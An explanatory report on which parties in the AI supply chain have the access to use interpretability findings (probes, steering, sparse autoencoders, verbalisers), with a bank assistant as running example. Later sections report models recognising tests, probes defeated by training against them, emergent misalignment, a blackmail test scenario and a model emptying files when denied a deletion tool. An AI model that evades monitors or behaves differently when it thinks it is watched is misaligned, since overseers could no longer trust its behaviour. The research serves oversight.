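# Who in the AI supply chain can act on interpretability findings

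## The AI supply chain and the levels of model access

Interpretability research examines the internals of trained AI models to find out how they produce their outputs. Its methods can, for example, detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity or suppress an unwanted behaviour while the model runs. Most of these methods need access to the model's internals. Few of the organisations that build on, deploy or audit the leading models have that access, because the companies that train those models mostly do not share it.

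Several organisations usually stand between the company that trains a model and the person who uses it. Researchers call the whole network the AI supply chain. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) treat one organisation as upstream of another when it supplies something that materially enables the other's AI work, and the recipient as downstream. Their dataset draws on more than 13,000 public documents and links about 9,700 organisations, from chip manufacturers to application builders. Coverage is densest around the 36 model providers where the search began, and private deals are missing. Roles often overlap. OpenAI, for example, is a research lab, a model provider and a chatbot operator.

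Four parties in the AI supply chain differ sharply in how much of a model they can see or alter. A foundation developer trains a general-purpose model and holds its weights, the numbers that determine what the model computes. A fine-tuner trains an existing model further, usually on examples from its own field. An API deployer builds a product on a model that it can only query over the internet, through an application programming interface (API). An auditor is an outside body that assesses a model or its developer.

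### A bank's customer assistant

A hypothetical bank wants an assistant in its mobile app to answer questions about accounts and loans. It buys one from a software vendor. The vendor can't train a large model from scratch, so it fine-tunes a foundation developer's model on banking conversations. A cloud host stores and runs the fine-tuned model. The bank adds written instructions for the model (a system prompt), connects its customer records, and hires an auditor to review the assistant before launch. In this example, the vendor is the fine-tuner and the bank is the API deployer.

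This arrangement is common. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) gives the real example of two firms that fine-tune OpenAI's models on their own legal data. It describes the work as joint production, in which the developer supplies the base model and computing power, and the downstream firm supplies data and expertise. The EU's AI Act names some of these roles. In the text published by the European Commission, a "provider" develops a system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and releases it under its own name, while a "deployer" uses a system under its own authority. The developer and the vendor would be providers. The bank would be a deployer, and perhaps also a provider if it put its own name on the assistant.

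Who holds the weights depends on where the fine-tuning happens. Amazon Bedrock, a service of the cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS), offers models from several developers. AWS lists Amazon's own Nova models and Anthropic's older Claude 3 Haiku among those that customers can fine-tune. According to AWS's *Encryption of custom models*, AWS manages the customised model and keeps its files in storage that AWS controls. AWS calls the result a private copy for the customer's use, but "private" refers to who may use the model and does not give the customer access to the model's internals.

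The developer is shut out too. AWS runs each developer's models in separate accounts that the developer cannot enter, as AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains, and AWS does not pass on the customers' inputs or the model's outputs. So if the bank's vendor used such a service, the company that knows the base model best would have no view of the vendor's version as it talked to customers. The model's internal activity during those conversations would exist only on the host's machines, and the host had no hand in designing the assistant. Two other arrangements look quite different. A developer that runs its own fine-tuning service, as OpenAI does, holds the fine-tuned weights along with the original ones. And a vendor that starts from an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, can hold everything itself. (A closed model is one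 whose developer keeps the weights back.)

The vendor can change the assistant's behaviour by sending new training data to the host, the bank by editing its instructions or records, and the developer by releasing a new base model. The vendor's route is the least secure, because the developer or host can close it. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and on January 6, 2027 it will stop existing customers from starting new fine-tuning jobs. A vendor on that service that discovered a fault in its model after that date could keep using the model for the time being, but could no longer retrain it there by itself.

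Decisions about release are layered in the same way. The developer decides whether to offer the base model, the vendor whether to sell its version, and the bank whether to put the assistant in front of customers. Upstream decisions override downstream ones. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, for instance, will shut down together with GPT-4o itself on January 14, 2027. The vendor may also be able to disable its own version. On Bedrock, a customer can encrypt its model with a key that it manages, and once the customer withdraws the key, AWS can no longer load the model. Withdrawing the key requires no knowledge of the model's internals. The auditor can only report what it finds to the bank and hope that the bank, or someone further up, acts.

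No one in the AI supply chain sees all of it. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) notes that downstream organisations often have little view of what happens upstream, whether or not they pay for the service. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, add that each party typically sees and controls only the components it manages. They give the hypothetical example of a workplace chatbot. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds their recent messages about deadlines, a separate classification service labels the case a mental health crisis, and the language model writes a crisis response, so ordinary stress ends in a formal report. Even someone with full access to the language model's internals would find little wrong with it, because the mistake arose in the classifier and in how the components were combined.

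### What there is to see inside a model

When a customer of the bank types "Can I repay my loan early?", the software cuts the message into tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The model passes these lists through a series of layers, and each layer multiplies and adds the numbers it receives to produce new ones.

The weights are the numbers that each layer multiplies by. A large model has billions of them, and they are set during training and stay the same for every customer. The activations are the intermediate results, and they change with every message. Much of interpretability involves finding out what patterns in the activations stand for. For example, a researcher might check whether some pattern appears whenever a customer sounds worried about money.

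At the end of the last layer the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, which researchers call a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. "Yes" might get 60 per cent and "No" 30. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next. The customer sees only the tokens that the software picked. Someone with access to token probabilities also sees that "No" was a serious contender, which is worth knowing if the bank's loans carry an early repayment charge. (Technical documents often give the logarithms of these figures, under the name log-probabilities.)

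A gradient measures how much a chosen result, such as the probability of "Yes", would rise or fall if one number in the calculation changed slightly. During training, developers compute gradients for all the weights and use them to adjust each weight in the direction that reduces the model's errors. Researchers can run the same computation on a finished model to learn which words in a message or which activations pushed it towards its answer. The computation works backwards through every layer, so anyone who wants gradients needs either the weights or a host willing to run it for them.

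### Black-box, grey-box, white-box and outside-the-box access

The usual names for levels of access come from security and software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) applied the terms black-, grey- and white-box access to AI audits and added the idea of outside-the-box access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail, with a table of what an auditor might receive at each level.

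Black-box access is the ability to send inputs and read outputs, but two organisations that both have it can learn very different amounts about a model. In the scheme of Charnock and colleagues, an auditor with black-box access may query the model before release, sample versions from different points in its training, read its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before its answer), switch off the safety filters around it, or test a variant that was never trained to refuse harmful requests. The bank, as an ordinary customer, can only query the finished product with the filters on.

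Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals to plain querying, but falls short of full access. It may include token probabilities, some activations, safety filter results, control over token sampling, or the ability to fine-tune the model on one's own data. These have little else in common, and an organisation with one may well lack the others.

White-box access is full access to a model's activations, gradients and weights, with the ability to change them. Charnock and colleagues also include the freedom to fine-tune with a custom loss function, which means choosing the training objective as well as the data.

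The two schemes classify fine-tuning differently. Casper and colleagues count all of it as white-box, while Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box. Charnock and colleagues' later scheme fits the supply chain better. The bank's vendor can retrain its model through the host's service without ever seeing an activation, so it can see almost nothing of how the change works. Calling its access white-box would misleadingly put it on a level with the developer.

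White-box access is also different from possessing the weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto" white-box access, in which auditors run whatever internal analysis they like on the developer's servers but cannot copy the weights. In their table of techniques, not being able to copy the weights is the only difference from full white-box access. A developer could therefore let an outsider study a closed model in depth without releasing it. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators were often restricted to black-box access, and that none had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model.

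Outside-the-box access covers training data, source code, documentation, the results of the developer's own tests, and conversations with the staff who did the work. Charnock and colleagues call this model information and grade it on a separate scale from minimal to comprehensive. For internal testing, the minimal grade is an assurance from the developer about what its tests found, and the comprehensive grade includes full reports and transcripts. Model information and access to the model itself cannot replace each other. Even an auditor who has the entire training set may find it very hard to detect, from outside the model, a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave, and an auditor who has only the weights cannot tell which problems the developer already knew about.

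### What counts as acting on a finding

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) calls interpretability work actionable if it yields insights about a model that guide actions with some aim beyond interpretability itself, such as safety or better performance. It defines an action as a human decision that would have gone differently without the insight. If the bank's auditor finds an odd pattern in the assistant's activations and everyone carries on as before, the finding has not led to an action in this sense.

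Orgad and colleagues grade interpretability work on two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies an action, from a remark that some result "could inform safety research" up to a full specification with code. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action helps. Early work on how models store facts ranked low on both because it recommended nothing in particular, but it later led to methods for editing those facts, which rank high on both. Proposals that are exact but untested fall in between. Even at a 2025 workshop devoted to actionable interpretability, 21.8 per cent of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who called the work insufficiently actionable.

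They also list five audiences who are supposed to act on interpretability findings. AI developers and researchers might curate training data or remove a behaviour, and need analyses of individual data points or methods for modifying behaviour. Deployment engineers debug failures in one application and want explanations of the model's errors. Domain experts, such as clinicians, check the model's reasoning against their own knowledge. End users decide whether to trust an answer. Policymakers and auditors enforce rules and need summaries of the whole system.

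The list groups people by what they want, not by their level of model access. It puts a deployment engineer at the foundation developer on the same line as one at the bank, although the first can inspect activations and the second can only send the assistant more questions. Orgad and colleagues write that most interpretability methods need direct access to weights and activations, which in effect limits them to open-weight models, while the safety concerns that motivate the research are largely about powerful closed models. A finding can therefore be concrete and well validated, but the organisation that needs it may be unable to use it.

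Dividing actions by what someone does about the model helps in following a finding along the supply chain. Suppose the assistant gives worse loan advice to customers who sound short of money.

- Detecting the problem means establishing that the model behaves this way, ideally before launch. By the standard of Orgad and colleagues it counts as an action only once somebody decides something differently because of it.
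- Monitoring the running model means checking live conversations for the problem, and alerting a person or blocking a reply when it appears.
- Changing the model means altering its behaviour, by further training, by editing its weights or by intervening in its activations as it runs.
- Restricting or withholding the model means leaving it as it is and limiting its use: keeping loan questions away from the assistant, delaying the launch, or taking it offline.

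The parties come to these tasks with very unequal access:

| Party | Role in the bank's case | Usual access to the model | Usual outside-the-box access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation developer | Trains the base model | White-box for its own model; may have none to versions that another company hosts | Full for its own training and tests; little about the vendor's data |
| Cloud host | Stores and runs the vendor's version | Holds the weights and the machines that run them | Little about how the developer trained the model |
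| Fine-tuner using a hosted service | The software vendor | Grey-box: queries and fine-tuning on its own data | Its own data and tests; published documents on the base model |
| Fine-tuner of an open-weight model | The vendor, had it chosen such a model | White-box | Its own data and tests; whatever the developer publishes |
| API deployer | The bank | Black-box, sometimes with token probabilities | Its own instructions, records and conversation logs |
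| Auditor | Reviews the assistant for the bank | Often only black-box, sometimes with the chain of thought | Whatever the bank, vendor or developer agrees to share |

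## Working out what access a finding requires

Making an interpretability finding can require very different access from using it. A researcher may need a model's activations to discover that it gives worse loan advice to customers who sound short of money, but a bank that uses the model needs only an email describing the problem to start testing for it.

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) divides white-box access into permission to inspect a model's internals and permission to modify them. Based on a review of published papers and interviews with researchers, it concludes that interpretability is among the kinds of AI research that need the most access, because it often requires both permissions. Using a finding, however, may require only one of them, or neither.

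### Probes, steering and sparse autoencoders

At each layer, the model represents a token as a vector h, a list of several thousand activations. A probe converts h into the probability that some property is present:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

The dot product w·h multiplies each number in h by the matching weight in w and adds up the results. The offset b shifts the total, and the sigmoid function converts it to a value p between 0 and 1. To find w and b, a researcher runs labelled examples through the model (say, messages from customers who do and don't sound short of money), saves h for each one, and fits an ordinary classifier. A few hundred examples are enough, according to *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026). Neither fitting nor running the probe changes the model. Fitting it requires activations from one layer, and running it later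 requires either the same layer's activations for each new message or a host that computes p for the user of the probe.

Access to a model's activations isn't always much help in detecting harmful requests. These requests tend to use different words from harmless ones, so a text-only classifier, which anyone can build, may do nearly as well as a probe. Tsatsos compared the two using AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher on prompts written so that alarming words appear in both safe and unsafe prompts, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" On a second set of prompts, the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the requests that sounded harmful but were not. Their lead on that set ranged from 0.03 to 0.20 depending on the model, so for at least one model, reading the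 activations added very little to reading the prompt.

Steering changes the activations while the model runs:

h' = h + αv

Here v is a direction and α sets how hard to push along it. The usual recipe for v, which *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) also follows, is to average the activations over examples that show a behaviour and subtract the average over examples that don't. Computing v therefore takes no more access than fitting a probe. Applying it does, because someone has to add v to the activations as the model generates its answer. The same list of numbers can even serve both purposes: as a probe's w it is useful to anyone who can read the layer, and as a steering vector only to someone who can write to it. (Prompting often steers a model at least as well, and needs neither.)

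Probes and steering vectors concern one property that a researcher chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, splits activations into many properties that nobody has specified. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, describe its two halves, an encoder and a decoder. In a simple version these are:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

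ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder turns h into a much longer list f of feature strengths, and the ReLU function sets every negative entry to zero. The decoder tries to rebuild h from f. Training adjusts both halves to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by λ, which pushes the SAE to represent each activation with only a few features. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the few strongest features. The features come without names, so a person or another model has to look at the texts that activate each one and guess what the texts have in common.

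Training an SAE requires a model's activations on a large body of text. Once trained, its encoder works as a set of probes, and each column of its decoder matrix, W_dec, is a direction that someone could steer with. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) surveys evaluation techniques and lists SAEs and steering vectors among those that need access only to individual layers. A host could therefore give an outsider access to one layer and keep the rest of the model closed.

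### Circuits and written descriptions of activations

Researchers use circuit tracing to look for the small part of a model that produces a given behaviour. For example, they might copy an activation from a run in which the customer sounds well off into a run in which the customer sounds poor, and see whether the loan advice improves. If it does, that activation probably carries the relevant information. Repeating the swap across layers and positions yields a map, or circuit. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an interpretable feature is usually spread over many neurons, which makes the map unmanageably large. They replace one component of each layer with a transcoder, a sparse substitute whose connections researchers can follow more easily.

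Circuit work requires reading and overwriting activations throughout the model, and often access to its weights and gradients, so Tlaie and Farrell place it at the white-box end of their scale.

Activation verbalisers produce ordinary sentences instead of numbers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic developed the best-known kind, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). An NLA consists of two language models. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of an input word and writes a description of that activation. The reconstructor tries to reproduce the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that let the reconstructor get close to the original, on the theory that such descriptions must contain much of what the activation encodes. The NLAs in the paper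 recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations. NLAs also invent details. Given a text about a historical dynasty, an NLA might name a king whom the text never mentions, so the researchers look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens.

Building an NLA requires more access than using one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start both halves as copies of the model under study, so they need its weights. Once trained, the verbaliser needs only activations from the one layer it was trained on. But the verbaliser is a retrained copy of the developer's model, so the developer could not simply give it to an auditor. The developer would have to run the verbaliser and pass on the text.

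A related tool, the activation oracle, answers questions about an activation, such as whether the model is aware of being tested. Being able to ask directly is convenient for an auditor with a specific worry, but the question also gives the oracle a cue to guess from. In tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, rewording a question moved the scores by up to 10 per cent.

### Influence functions and weight editing

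Influence functions connect a model's behaviour to its training data. They estimate how the error on some test case would change if a given training example had counted for slightly more. In the standard form,

influence = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(train)

where L is the model's error, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the weights, and H is a matrix of second derivatives that accounts for how the weights interact. A large negative value means that the training example helped, and a large positive one means that it did harm. For a model with billions of weights, H is far too big to compute exactly, so researchers approximate it.

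The method requires gradients and the training data, so it needs both white-box and outside-the-box access. Acting on the result usually means removing or correcting examples and training again. A robotics project cited by Orgad and colleagues used influence functions to pick out harmful demonstrations and got state-of-the-art results with a third of the original data. The bank's software vendor could do something similar with its banking conversations if it held the weights. If it uses a hosted service, it has the data but can't compute the gradients it needs to identify which conversations to remove.

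Weight editing changes what a model has learned without retraining it. One family of methods treats part of a layer as a lookup table, in which a weight matrix W turns a key vector k (standing for, say, a particular loan product) into a value vector Wk that holds facts about that product. To correct a fact, the editor replaces W with a matrix W' such that W'k equals the desired value, keeping the change small so that other keys give nearly the same results as before. Finding the right layer and making the edit both require white-box access. Once the host serves the edited model, every customer gets the correction without needing white-box access.

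### Token probabilities and chain of thought

The formula that converts logits, here written z, into token probabilities is called softmax:

p(token i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of token more or less random. Someone without these probabilities can estimate them by asking the same question repeatedly, but this takes many queries. Suppose the assistant would answer "No" 30 per cent of the time. After 100 tries, the bank's estimate would have a standard error of almost 5 percentage points. An answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would take 10,000 tries, on average, to appear once. With token probabilities, the bank could get either figure exactly from a single query, at least for answers one token long.

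Charnock and colleagues list lower variance as a benefit of giving evaluators these numbers. They also warn that the numbers can reveal a model's size and details of its architecture, which makes even this modest grey-box access sensitive.

Reading the chain of thought takes only black-box access, if the company displays it. Charnock and colleagues note that it can help an auditor tell whether a model failed a task because it could not do it or declined to try. But a model's written output may omit information that its activations contain. In their pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which NLA descriptions indicated that the model took a conversation for a test, but its written output did not mention this.

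### Which findings someone without access can use

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another language to messages written entirely in English. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied NLAs to these conversations, the descriptions referred to Russian well before any Russian text appeared, as though the user were a native Russian speaker writing in English. That led the researchers to the training data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with untranslated replies.

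The researchers needed the model's internals to form the hypothesis, but much less access to follow it up. In one check, they replaced "vodka" with "champagne" in the user's message, and the model still answered in Russian. Anyone who can send the model a message can run that test. A fine-tuner could also search its own training set for half-translated data without knowing anything about activations.

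Rewriting test conversations to look more realistic made NLA descriptions mention testing less often. The rewritten conversations are plain text, so an auditor with black-box access could use them on the same model. But the auditor could not examine the next version's internals to confirm that the conversations still had this effect.

Orgad and colleagues give two more cases. Some researchers extracted new concepts from a chess-playing model's internals and taught them to human players, who needed no access to the model. Others used influence functions to work out which worked examples in a prompt help a model and which hurt it. Their analysis required gradients, but the result was a better prompt.

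In each of these cases the finding ended up as something a person could read or type, but a steering vector is a list of numbers. If a researcher published one that removed the bias against poorer customers, the bank could download the file but couldn't send its 8,192 numbers to the model as a vector, because the API accepts only text. The bank couldn't use a probe's weights either. It would have to persuade the host to apply the vector or probe, or ask the researcher for test questions that bring out the bias. Those questions would show whether the assistant has the problem in general, but they wouldn't flag the particular conversation in which a customer is getting bad advice, as a probe might.

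Sometimes the party without access makes the discovery. The bank could establish the bias on its own by sending pairs of messages that differ only in how well off the customer sounds. The vendor or the host would then have to make any correction beyond a change to the bank's instructions.

### Whether a finding carries over to another model

A researcher who publishes a probe has usually fitted it to an open-weight model, which is often not the one the reader wants to monitor. Even if the bank's vendor had started from that model, fine-tuning would have changed the weights.

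Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, explain why a probe can't be reused unchanged on a separately trained model. If the models differ in width, w has the wrong number of entries. Even if the widths match, position 512 in one model's vector, for example, has no particular relation to position 512 in the other's. The best layer to read may also differ. SAEs and steering vectors have the same problems.

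Findings are easier to apply to fine-tuned copies and new versions when those start from the old weights. Tsatsos trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet AUC on the main test changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. From the angles alone, one would expect the old probes to keep 82 to 86 per cent of the separation between the two groups of prompts in the reasoning models, but they kept 88 to 98 per cent.

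These numbers are encouraging, but AUC measures only how well a probe ranks prompts, and an alarm also needs a threshold. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) set a threshold using one kind of harmless prompt and got too many false alarms on another. So a vendor that reuses a probe should expect to reset its threshold using its own customers' ordinary messages.

How well a probe works later in training also depends on its design. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) tested probes from early stages of a model's training on later stages. One design still had an AUC of about 0.75 at the end, while another's fell from 0.67 to 0.56, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

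Training that works against the probe is much more damaging. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models to score well on a probe for harmful replies. The models' activations shifted until the original probe no longer caught such replies. Probes refitted during training turned by up to about 90 degrees, at which point the old direction gives no information about the new one. A downstream company cannot tell from the outside whether the developer trained the latest version of its model this way.

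Moving a probe between unrelated models requires a translation step. Alpman and Altun ran the same 600 ordinary sentences through two models, computed the rotation that best lined up the two sets of activations, and applied it to the probe's weights. Across 30 pairings of six models from four families, the rotated probes kept 94 to 99.5 per cent of their above-chance AUC on tasks where the answer depends on the input, such as spotting unsafe prompts. Bakker and Louizos instead describe each activation by its angles to the activations for a shared set of reference examples. Their probes kept at least 85 per cent on average, but on one set of trivia questions AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.73. In Alpman and Altun's comparison, rotation beat the reference-example method by 0.11 to 0.19.

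Transfer was worse for probes that predict what the model itself will do. Alpman and Altun tried to detect sycophancy, meaning whether a model changes its answer to agree with the user. AUC dropped from 0.82 to 0.62 with one type of probe and from 0.78 to 0.71 with another. Part of the reason is that the models were sycophantic on different questions, which realigning coordinates can't fix. For the bank, a borrowed probe for whether a customer sounds short of money would probably work better than one for whether the assistant is about to give poor advice, although the second is closer to what the bank wants to know.

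Results on transferring SAEs between models are mixed. Tsatsos summarises earlier work in which an SAE trained on the base version of Mistral-7B preserved 98.85 per cent of the chat version's performance, compared with 99.01 per cent for an SAE trained on the chat version itself. The same experiment went badly on a small Gemma model. *DLM-Scope* (2026) studied a diffusion language model, which fills in masked text instead of writing from left to right, and found good transfer at every tested layer except the deepest. Chen and colleagues moved SAEs from smaller models to larger ones. The transferred SAEs performed clearly worse than SAEs trained on the larger models, but using them as a starting point cut the computation needed for training by 30 to 50 per cent.

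Verbalisers still work after light fine-tuning but fail after heavy retraining. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied NLAs to models that had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The descriptions stayed about as accurate as before on three of four base models. On the largest, Llama-3.3-70B, the share of variation they captured fell by 24 to 39 percentage points on prompts about the secret. The original NLA was useless for a coding model that its developer had trained on a further 5.5 trillion tokens. Training a new one is impractical for most auditors because it would cost more than the audit, according to *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). In that study, verbalisers not adapted to the fine-tuned copies still named the secret word at 14 to 27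 per cent of text positions, which may well be enough for an auditor who can read many positions.

Steering vectors also keep some of their effect after translation. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) found that translated vectors scored 5.6 points lower than native ones on a measure of how faithfully the output followed the intended concept. Chen and colleagues used translated vectors to make a model answer in another language, which worked well for some languages and poorly for others.

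All of these methods still require access to the target model. Fitting a rotation requires its activations, though only for 600 sentences, and running the result requires more. Transfer saves the work of collecting labels and training, which helps a vendor that holds its own weights or an auditor to whom the host has given access, but not the bank.

### Sharing activations and sharing scores

Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, so its layers output 80 × 8,192 = 655,360 numbers per token. At two bytes each, that is about 1.3 MB per token, or 1.3 TB per million tokens. The text of a million tokens, roughly a thousand customer conversations of a thousand tokens each, would take up about 4 MB.

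A linear probe on one layer needs 8,192 multiplications per token. The model performs around 70 billion, so the extra work is negligible. At two bytes each, the probe's scores take 2 MB per million tokens, compared with 16 GB for that layer's activations and 1.3 TB for the activations of all layers. A provider could therefore return probe scores with far less data than raw activations would require. Alpman and Altun timed a probe at 0.0037 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, against 158 milliseconds for a separate text classifier that screens for malicious instructions.

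Fitting the probe also takes little data. One activation from one layer for each of 500 labelled messages comes to 8 MB. The provider could release that sample to a customer, or accept the customer's labels and fit the probe itself. Providers have reasons to refuse, such as protecting trade secrets, but the volume of data is not a good one.

The compute requirements are very different for an NLA, which writes about 500 tokens to describe a single activation. If the verbaliser is as large as the model under study, describing every token multiplies the compute needed by several hundred. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe more than about 10,000 tokens of a transcript.

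Scores also cover only the properties that someone chose to measure. A probe for financial distress would not have revealed the half-translated training data that caused the replies in Russian. Scores are enough to monitor for a known problem, but searching for unknown problems requires the activations, or someone with access to them who is willing to look.

The table below lists the minimum access each method requires, based on classifications by Bucknall and Trager, Tlaie and Farrell, and Charnock and colleagues.

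| Method | Minimum access to make a finding | Minimum access to use it directly | What can reach someone with only black-box access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Grey-box: one layer's activations for labelled examples | Grey-box: the same layer's activations for each new input | Scores or alerts, if the host provides them |
| Steering | Grey-box: one layer's activations for contrasting examples; testing the vector takes the ability to change activations | Ability to change activations as the model runs: white-box, unless the host offers it as a limited service | Test prompts for the behaviour that the vector affects |
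| Sparse autoencoder | Grey-box: one layer's activations over a large body of text | Grey-box to read features; as for steering to change them | Feature names that suggest what to test |
| Circuit tracing | White-box | White-box | A written explanation of the behaviour |
| Natural language autoencoder | White-box to train it | Grey-box: one layer's activations, plus the trained verbaliser | Descriptions, warnings and more realistic test prompts |
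| Influence functions | White-box, plus the training data | Control over the training data and the ability to retrain | Warnings about faulty data; better examples for prompts |
| Weight editing | White-box | White-box | The edited model, if the host serves it |
| Token probabilities | Grey-box | Grey-box | Rough estimates from repeated queries |
| Chain-of-thought reading | Black-box, if the provider shows the reasoning | Black-box, if the provider shows the reasoning | The reasoning itself, or a summary of it |

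## How foundation developers act on findings before and after release

A foundation developer has white-box access to its own model, holds the training data and can retrain the model, so it can use every method in the table above. It can also act earlier than anyone else. If its researchers find a fault during training, it can change the data. If they find one in a checkpoint (a saved version that might become the product), it can rework that version or hold it back. After release, it can monitor live traffic. Companies have published cases from each stage, but in several of them the finding's only visible result was a passage in a report.

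Most of the cases come from system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's tests and risks. Developers choose what to include, so the public record probably omits some failures and many routine fixes.

### Changing the data or the training

A model fine-tuned on code with hidden security holes, or on wrong medical advice, may start to give malicious answers about unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, OpenAI researchers looked for its cause inside GPT-4o. They fine-tuned copies of the model on incorrect answers, used a sparse autoencoder to compare the activations before and after fine-tuning, and identified the features that had grown stronger. They then steered the model with those features to see which ones changed its behaviour.

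The "toxic persona" feature had the strongest effect. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the copies damaged by fine-tuning made them behave better. The model had apparently learned this kind of character from its general training text, and fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthened it. That would explain why the damage spreads far beyond the subject of the fine-tuning.

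In some runs the feature grew stronger when only 5 per cent of the training examples were wrong, before ordinary test questions showed any misalignment. A developer could therefore use it as an early warning. The repair needed no access to internals at all: further fine-tuning on a few hundred correct examples restored normal behaviour. OpenAI had damaged these copies on purpose, for research, and no product decision depended on the result. (Anthropic's persona vectors, a related technique, can screen training data before fine-tuning starts.)

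Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes monitoring of this kind on a production model. Researchers periodically sampled transcripts from the later phase of training, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. They measured SAE features for concepts they had listed in advance, such as deception, distress and reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task properly), and flagged a transcript if a feature's peak strength fell in the top 1 per cent of a reference set. A Claude model then grouped the flagged transcripts and helped discard the uninteresting ones, such as those in which Mythos Preview was only reading about deception. People reviewed the most worrying of the rest.

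One flagged transcript exposed a bug in a training task that involved deleting files. The bug had left the model without a deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. As it did so, a feature that the researchers had labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active. The solution was valid, so a grader looking only at the result would have had no reason to mark it down. Anthropic worried that training on such episodes might teach the model to ignore implied restrictions elsewhere.

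Anthropic writes that it sometimes fixed training problems that this monitoring found. This is the best-documented case of internal findings changing how a company trained a production model, and it counts as an action by the standard of Orgad and colleagues. The size of the benefit is unknown because Anthropic doesn't report how many fixes it made or compare the model with one trained without them. Anthropic used the same procedure for Claude Opus 4.7.

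The reported response went less far when Opus 4.6 unexpectedly replied in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw the same pattern in conversations that switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. They do not report that Anthropic removed the half-translated training data or retrained the model in response, though the fault appeared in early checkpoints, when there was still time to do so.

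Developers can sometimes find faulty data more quickly by searching the training data than by studying the model's internals. When Anthropic investigated why Mythos Preview had become more prone to overeager actions during training, it had trouble tying the change to particular features, but it traced some of the behaviour by searching the training data for phrases and commands the model had used.

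### Examining a checkpoint before release

Before release, developers put a model through simulated situations to see whether it misbehaves. In one Anthropic simulation, the model reads emails showing that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, and researchers check whether it blackmails the engineer. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes the results harder to interpret. If the model behaves well only because it treats the emails as fake, the developer learns little about what it would do with real ones.

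Anthropic weakens the model's internal representation of being tested and then repeats the test. For Mythos Preview, researchers computed a steering vector from pairs of prompts that differed in whether an agent recognised a test. They computed two more vectors, for being monitored and for behaving differently when unobserved. During the simulations, they subtracted these vectors at every layer, scaled to about a tenth of the typical size of the activations. Stronger steering tended to produce strange output. Since any disturbance might change behaviour, they also tried vectors built from irrelevant contrasts, such as a train arriving and a train leaving.

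Anthropic found that misaligned behaviour rose moderately with the suppression. Cooperation with harmful user requests rose most, deception and obedience to harmful system prompts rose less, and power-seeking and self-preservation hardly changed. Even with the suppression, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without it.

Anthropic had run earlier versions of the experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and on Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Suppression made Sonnet 4.5 misbehave more often in some tests. In Opus 4.6, one vector that contrasted tests with ordinary conversations caused a moderate increase in misbehavior, while the other vectors and the random ones had much smaller effects. The altered Opus 4.6 did worse than unaltered Opus 4.5 but better than unaltered Sonnet 4.5.

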